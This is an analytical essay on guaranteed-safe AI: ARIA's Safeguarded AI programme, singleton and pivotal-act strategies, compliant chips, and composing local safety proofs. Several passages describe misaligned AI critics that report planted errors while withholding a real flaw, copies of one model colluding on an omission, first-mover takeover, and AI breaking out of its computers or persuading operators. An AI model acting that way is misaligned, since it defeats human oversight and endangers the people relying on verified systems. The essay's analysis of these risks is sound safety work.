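If people have to rely on AIs they don't fully trust, they can use several. Three AIs could write models of the same grid separately, and engineers would investigate wherever the models disagreed. If each AI has a 10 per cent chance of leaving out the behaviour of the solar farms, and they fail independently, all three will leave it out only once in a thousand cases. But AIs that learn from the same textbooks can miss the same things. If half of each AI's 10 per cent chance comes from a gap in the textbooks, all three will leave out the solar farms' behaviour at least 5 per cent of the time, and adding more AIs won't reduce that 5 per cent. Misaligned AIs might also agree on the same omission, particularly if they are copies of one model.

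Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using other AIs as critics to attack proposed specifications and construct cases where two candidates give different verdicts. This keeps part of what makes proofs so useful, because a flaw in a specification is also hard to find but easy to check. Once a critic points out that an empty list satisfies the sorting rule, anyone can see that the rule is inadequate, whatever the critic's motives. No critic can show just as clearly that a specification is good enough, so when a long search finds no flaws, people must still rely on the critic's skill and willingness to find them.

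Developers could measure how well a critic finds errors by planting some. If it finds 19 of 20 planted errors, it will probably find most unintentional mistakes of the same kind. But a misaligned critic could report every planted error and still withhold a real one that served its goals. If developers rewarded critics for finding flaws that their rivals missed, a critic that withheld a flaw would lose rewards to its rivals, unless they withheld it too.

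Measurements of the real system can also expose errors in a world model. Engineers could run a model of a power grid on ten years of records and check whether it predicts what happened. That would reveal a wrong figure for everyday demand, but not a missing effect that appears only in a kind of fault the grid has never had.

All these methods still require people to read something in the end. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a world model should be easier to read than the AI that acts in it, just as the rules of chess are shorter than any program that plays chess well. This argument is persuasive for chess and processors, because people designed their rules. For a power grid, whether it holds depends on how much of the weather, the customers and the equipment the model has to include. Even for a single theorem, nobody seems to have checked the 5,600 lines of definitions.

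In a 2026 thesis for ARIA, Ammann assumes that AI can greatly speed up this work "without needing to be blindly trusted". Ammann also leaves open how much help people can get from AI, since that "still depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are", and whether leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. This is a significant concession, because the programme's attraction was that its guarantees would not depend on the AI's aims. People can trust a proof that has passed the checker whatever the aims of the AI that wrote it, but they can trust a world model or specification in this way only as far as they can find its errors and omissions.

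## One decisive system or many separate deployments?

A safety proof covers only the system it describes, so one company's sound proof protects nobody from another company's dangerous AI that has no proof. Yudkowsky and MIRI hoped that the first superintelligence would be Friendly and would then stop anyone from building a worse one. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, the largest funded effort in the newer group, planned to put verified systems into a few industries and hoped the results would persuade other developers to accept the same checks.

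### Building the first superintelligence

In a 2006 essay, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its territory. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or a set of global rules with effective enforcement. Bostrom thought a singleton could avoid wars and arms races because it would have no rivals.

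Yudkowsky's 2004 essay on coherent extrapolated volition describes one AI acting for all of humanity, not several AIs bargaining with each other. His 2008 chapter on global risk describes a "first-mover effect", in which the outcome would depend almost entirely on the first AI to pass some threshold, such as the ability to keep improving itself. This assumes that such an AI could wipe out humanity if it were unfriendly, and that it could prevent a hostile AI from appearing or doing harm if it were Friendly.

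The same chapter sorts strategies by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if even a small group defects, and Yudkowsky called such strategies unworkable. A majoritarian strategy needs the cooperation of most members of a large group, such as a legislature. A local strategy needs only enough talent, will and money in one place to complete a particular task. Building the first Friendly AI is a local strategy, which explains its appeal to a small non-profit that could not expect to persuade every government.

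In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky later wanted the first AI to perform one "pivotal act" rather than carry out the whole of humanity's extrapolated wishes. A pivotal act is a large task that prevents other people from building an AI that destroys the world. His example was an AI that melts every graphics processor, the kind of chip on which developers train AI. He offered this as a rough guide to how much power such an act would take, not as his actual proposal. He also argued that no AI weak enough to be safe by default could perform a pivotal act.

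Suppose ten laboratories each build a superintelligence, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of making a fatal mistake. The chance that at least one does is about 65 per cent. If the first laboratory's AI could stop the other nine projects, the risk would fall to 10 per cent. This is the best argument for the older plan, and it doesn't depend on the first laboratory being unusually wise.

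But the argument treats the 10 per cent as fixed. A laboratory that has to finish before nine others will have less time to check its work, and if haste raises its own risk above 65 per cent, the plan makes matters worse. The plan also depends entirely on one design. A mistake in the goal of an ordinary AI might ruin a company, but in a singleton it affects everyone, and nobody has the power to correct it.

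The plan would also concentrate power in whoever built the AI. Yudkowsky saw this problem in 2004, and one aim of coherent extrapolated volition was to give people no reason to fight over the AI's initial program. That works only if outsiders believe the programmers have given themselves no special say. A government that learned of the project would have to take the programmers' word for both their intentions and their mathematics. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who once worked at MIRI, objected in 2022 that a company planning a pivotal act on its own would frighten its rivals into racing harder and make cooperation less likely. This objection applies even if the company has good intentions.

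### Scaffolding, plans for the whole world, and chips

Omohundro proposed a more gradual route in a 2014 paper on autonomous technology. He compared his "scaffolding" strategy to the wooden frame that ancient builders used to hold up a stone arch until it was complete and could stand on its own. People start with a system that provably runs only on specified hardware, uses only specified resources and shuts down under specified conditions. They use it to help design a more powerful system and prove that one safe, then repeat the process, loosening the limits as their understanding grows. The eventual goal is a global infrastructure that protects people from harmful AI.

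The guaranteed-safe AI strategy never stakes everything on one untried design, and people can approve each new system from outside. But in its early stages, nothing stops a competitor from skipping the safeguards, and that competitor will probably finish sooner.

Dalrymple's 2022 draft, the Open Agency Architecture, kept an aim on the scale of the singleton but divided the work. Its steps are to understand the problem, devise a plan, examine the plan and carry it out, and no single agent does all of them. The plan in question was meant to end the "acute risk period", the time during which somebody could cause an existential catastrophe by building the wrong AI. Dalrymple listed hypotheses that would have to be true:

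- AI can help to build a world model that covers enough of the world to end the acute risk period, and that human scientists between them fully understand.
- A verifier can establish, with high confidence, how well an AI's policy performs in that model and whether it is safe.
- Such verification becomes feasible soon enough for a coalition able to carry out the plan to prefer it to the alternatives.

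The last hypothesis is that enough powerful groups would find verified AI worth waiting for. Dalrymple's approach depends on this political support, whereas the builders of a singleton could act without a coalition.

Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 paper offers a different way to restrain people who do not want to cooperate. They call it provably compliant hardware, meaning equipment that provably obeys a formal specification. For an AI chip, it could work like this:

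1. The manufacturer seals the chip in a case that senses tampering, along with a secret cryptographic key that the chip needs in order to work.
2. Before running a program, the chip demands a proof certificate that the program obeys certain rules.
3. It also checks for a current licence. If nobody renews the licence, the chip stops.
4. If somebody opens the case, the chip erases its key and becomes useless.

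A verified gatekeeper in one company restrains only that company's AI, whereas compliant chips would restrain everyone who used them, including people with no interest in safety. One Taiwanese company makes most advanced chips, using machines that only one Dutch company sells, so a few governments might be able to impose the rule on nearly all new ones. The rule would not cover the millions of chips already in use, and better algorithms may reduce the number of chips that a dangerous AI needs.

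Whoever wrote the rules for those chips would have enormous power. If the rules bound the whole world and nobody could escape them, they would fit Bostrom's definition of a singleton. Their advantage over a superintelligent singleton is that people could read and change them.

### ARIA's original plan

ARIA published its first thesis for Safeguarded AI in February 2024 and backed the programme with £59 million. Under the 2024 thesis, which Ammann later revised, each part of the programme was meant to refute a sceptical claim. The tooling part would produce a common language for world models, specifications and proofs, to refute the claim that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world. The machine-learning part would train a controller with proven safety bounds that also outperformed uncertified controllers, because sceptics said such systems could not compete. The applications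 part would show that organisations would use such systems.

The thesis proposed early demonstrations in areas such as electricity grids, supply chains and clinical trials. Scientists already understand these areas fairly well, but companies there hesitate to use AI because they can't rely on it. Dalrymple wanted the programme to end with a convincing demonstration in at least one area where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. ARIA described these projects as a proof of concept that others would copy elsewhere.

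Saving electricity was only part of the purpose. Dalrymple thought that if scientists agreed that verified AI was feasible and profitable, the leading developers might agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. The agreement would last until such systems could defend humanity against rogue AIs. It was the nearest thing in the newer programme to a replacement for the singleton, and Dalrymple supported the idea with a small mathematical model.

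Two players each choose between safe designs and mainstream AI. A catastrophe is worth 0 to both. If mainstream AI turns out well, winning the race with it is worth 1 and losing the race to it is worth 0.1. Dalrymple assumed a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe with mainstream AI and 0.6 per cent with a safe design. He also assumed that safe designs would be needed for ten years and would earn about 17 per cent of mainstream profits during that time. The table gives the expected value to one player.

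| | The other player chooses safe designs | The other player chooses mainstream AI |
|---|---|---|
| **This player chooses safe designs** | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| **This player chooses mainstream AI** | 0.51 | 0.28 |

If both players choose safe designs, neither gains by switching alone, since 0.66 is more than 0.51. The same is true if both choose mainstream AI, since 0.28 is more than 0.08. Both outcomes are therefore stable. On these figures, a player should choose safe designs only if it thinks the other is at least about 57 per cent likely to do so. An agreement whose terms both sides can check would give them that confidence. For that reason, Dalrymple wrote in the programme's thesis that its tools should be open, as a basis for a global system in which rival developers could verify one another's certificates.

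The agreement would depend heavily on how risky the players believe mainstream AI is. With everything else unchanged, a player who puts the chance of catastrophe from mainstream AI below about 34 per cent does better by defecting, even if the other player is certain to cooperate. The thesis sets this chance at 50 per cent because that is the least confident estimate, and it gives no evidence that developers share it. Many would give a much lower figure.

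The agreement depends just as much on trust in the winner. Dalrymple assumed that a player who lost to a safe design would keep at least 99 per cent of the value, because the winner would share control. If the loser kept only a tenth, as it does when mainstream AI wins, mutual restraint would be worth about 0.36 to each player and defection about 0.48, so nobody would have a reason to wait. The problem of concentrated power that weakened the singleton plan could therefore also break this agreement.

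### The machine-learning strand and its end

In June 2025, ARIA invited bids for a single grant of £18 million to run all the machine-learning research. It imagined a secure production facility that would contain powerful AI and use it to make narrower systems with mathematical guarantees. The terms were strict because the work could also help people misuse AI. Companies and universities could not run the facility directly. The operator had to be a British non-profit with very strong computer security and a board whose only mission was to serve humanity. Applicants could use up to ten pages to describe their technical plans and up to forty to describe their organisation.

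ARIA never awarded the grant. Shortly before the 1 October deadline, Dalrymple told colleagues that he would more likely than not choose none of the applicants, and ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop at once. Dalrymple described the conversation in an interview with ARIA published on 28 November 2025. Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so general models seemed likely to acquire the necessary skills without the grant.

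But the organisation was also meant to show how a group could hold dangerous AI securely and answer to the public for it. A more capable commercial model does not replace that part of the plan.

In the interview, Dalrymple also said he now favoured working on a formally verified firewall instead of a power grid. The firewall would protect internet connections, including those that run power and water systems. He expected general AI to make sophisticated cyberattacks available to more people. He also wanted results sooner, and software can be tested and improved much faster than a grid.

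### What the first applications produced

ARIA had meanwhile funded a first round of application projects, mainly to learn what users needed and to draft models by hand. One concerned Britain's future electricity network, in which millions of electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries could shift their demand to suit the grid. A central controller can't manage so many devices, so the researchers studied a method that lets each device learn to make its own decisions while cooperating with the others. The University of Oxford (2025) reported that grid operators had not adopted this method because it lacked safety guarantees.

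The project's website, PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, lists a 2026 method for coordinating many devices while accounting for uncertainty and the network's limits. It also reports that AI data centres could help stabilise the grid's frequency. These results are useful, but the claim that a method accounts for the network's limits is weaker than a proven bound on the chance of exceeding them.

Another team, from the start-up HASH, spent 2025 studying how safeguarded AI might be used in supply chains, especially for medicines, and what stood in the way. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of its processes and identified promising uses. By 2026 it was working with industrial partners. The published results from both projects are groundwork. Under ARIA's earlier timetable, full products or real pilot systems would have been built in two to four areas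 by the end of 2027.

ARIA cancelled that second phase in early 2026. The applications were meant to demonstrate a safer way to release powerful AI than through a general-purpose chatbot. According to Ammann's programme page, the plan had relied on the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, which rapid progress had proved false. The first-phase projects could run to their planned end, and a few might receive extensions. Dalrymple became technical adviser, and Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director.

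### From consensus to resilience

In her May 2026 thesis, Ammann wrote that timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would therefore concentrate on societal resilience, which means making the world harder to damage, whatever other people's AI does. The £18 million went to the tooling, and cybersecurity became the initial focus. Ammann still hoped that working examples would change what people think is achievable, but the programme no longer relied on developers agreeing to restrain themselves.

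| Part of the programme | Earlier plan | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tooling | A common language and platform for models, specifications and proofs | Larger budget and wider scope |
| Machine learning | £18 million for one non-profit with a secure facility | ARIA cancelled it in 2025 |
| Applications, first phase | Small projects to study users' needs and draft models | Projects run to their scheduled end |
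| Applications, second phase | Two to four products or pilots in areas such as energy | ARIA cancelled it and turned to verified security software |

The new money for applications came in a £20 million call for proposals on 20 May 2026. In it, Ammann argues that attackers have the advantage today only because of how people build software. Defenders have to secure every way in because an attacker needs only one. But an attack through code works by making a program do something its designers never intended. If the designers specify everything the program may do and prove that it does nothing else, there is no unintended behavior to exploit. HACMS had shown the promise of this approach on a real helicopter, and AI could now make the proofs much less work.

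The argument is sound for the attacks it covers, but it excludes tricking employees, exploiting badly configured systems, tampering by suppliers and collecting information that leaks physically from hardware. By the call's estimate, pure attacks on code account for 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cybercrime, so even perfect verified software would leave most of that cost in place.

ARIA planned to give three to six "blue teams" about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each to build and verify software, and to fund one independent "red team" to attack it. In each eight-week cycle, a blue team builds for six weeks, the red team attacks for one, and the blue team spends the last week studying the results and choosing a harder target. Suggested targets include a new front end for SSH, the system that administrators use to log in to remote servers, and the software that runs AI models for customers.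 Teams must publish their specifications and proofs for anyone to inspect.

The red team is included because a specification may leave out a real form of attack. It can watch the blue teams build, but it then has one week to attack several systems at once. A failure to break in would be weaker evidence of security than the result of the six-week trial in HACMS.

The first deadline was 1 July 2026, and a further call for blue teams opened on 4 September. That call takes applications on a rolling basis, in quarterly rounds. One round closed on 31 October, and Ammann's programme planned to notify its applicants on 30 November. In mid-November the programme was still promising on its website to announce the winners of the first round in the coming months, so nobody could yet judge the new direction by its results. The theoretical work was further along, with 22 theory projects listed in August,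 15 of them still active.

### Do local guarantees add up?

If AI systems are deployed one at a time, each with its own guarantee, those guarantees must still hold when the systems interact. Ink & Switch, a research laboratory that has studied supply chains for the programme, describes a surge in demand for vaccines during a pandemic, when factories are short of staff and refrigerated transport is scarce. A choice that makes sense for one site can cause a shortage several steps down the supply chain.

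In a hypothetical example, two regional health services each use a verified AI to manage vaccines. Each has a proof that its clinics will almost certainly not run out if the service can draw 600 doses from a national reserve in an emergency. The reserve holds 1,000 doses. When a pandemic reaches both regions at once, they need a total of 1,200, and one region runs short. Both proofs were valid, but their assumptions could not both hold when the two regions had an emergency at the same time.

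Computer scientists handle this with rely–guarantee reasoning, in which each proof specifies what its system relies on from the others and what it guarantees them in return. Here, each service would rely on 500 doses and guarantee to take no more than 500. The two proofs would then be compatible, although each region would have to keep more stock of its own. The method works only if somebody knows that both services depend on the same reserve, and competing companies may not want to tell each other what their systems depend on.

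Dalrymple's thesis listed how to build global safety proofs from local ones as an open question. There has been some progress. The reading list of Ammann's thesis includes an April 2026 paper by Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, two of the programme's theorists, on combining the energy-like quantities that engineers use to prove stability. Such results help when engineers design the parts to work together, but much less in a market where anyone can add a new AI without any guarantees about its behaviour.

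### Is there a replacement for the singleton?

A large advantage of the domain-by-domain plan over the singleton is that partial success is still useful. A verified SSH front end protects every server that installs it, even if the rest of the programme fails, and engineers can correct mistakes in its specification. A partly successful attempt to build a singleton, by contrast, might produce an AI powerful enough to threaten the world but too weak or too badly designed to protect it.

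But a verified grid can't stop a company on another continent from training a dangerous AI, and preventing that was the singleton's main purpose. The newer programme has proposed three substitutes. One was the agreement among developers in Dalrymple's thesis, which needed about ten years of mutual restraint and which ARIA no longer counts on. Another is compliant hardware. It comes closest to replacing the singleton because it could restrain people who never agreed to anything, but governments would have to require it in almost every advanced chip.

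The third substitute is resilience, which accepts that somebody may build a dangerous AI and tries to limit what it can do. Verified software could close many of its easiest routes into power stations and laboratories. It could also help contain AI by making powerful models harder to steal and less able to break out of the computers that run them. But an intelligent attacker will look for whatever remains undefended, and may turn from hacking computers to persuading the people who operate them.

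Resilience is therefore a sensible use of £59 million, and a better choice for a public agency than trying to build the first superintelligence. It suits dangers that grow slowly enough for defenders to keep up. If Yudkowsky is right that one AI could suddenly outstrip every defence, somebody still has to stop it from being built, and ARIA's programme no longer has a plan for that.
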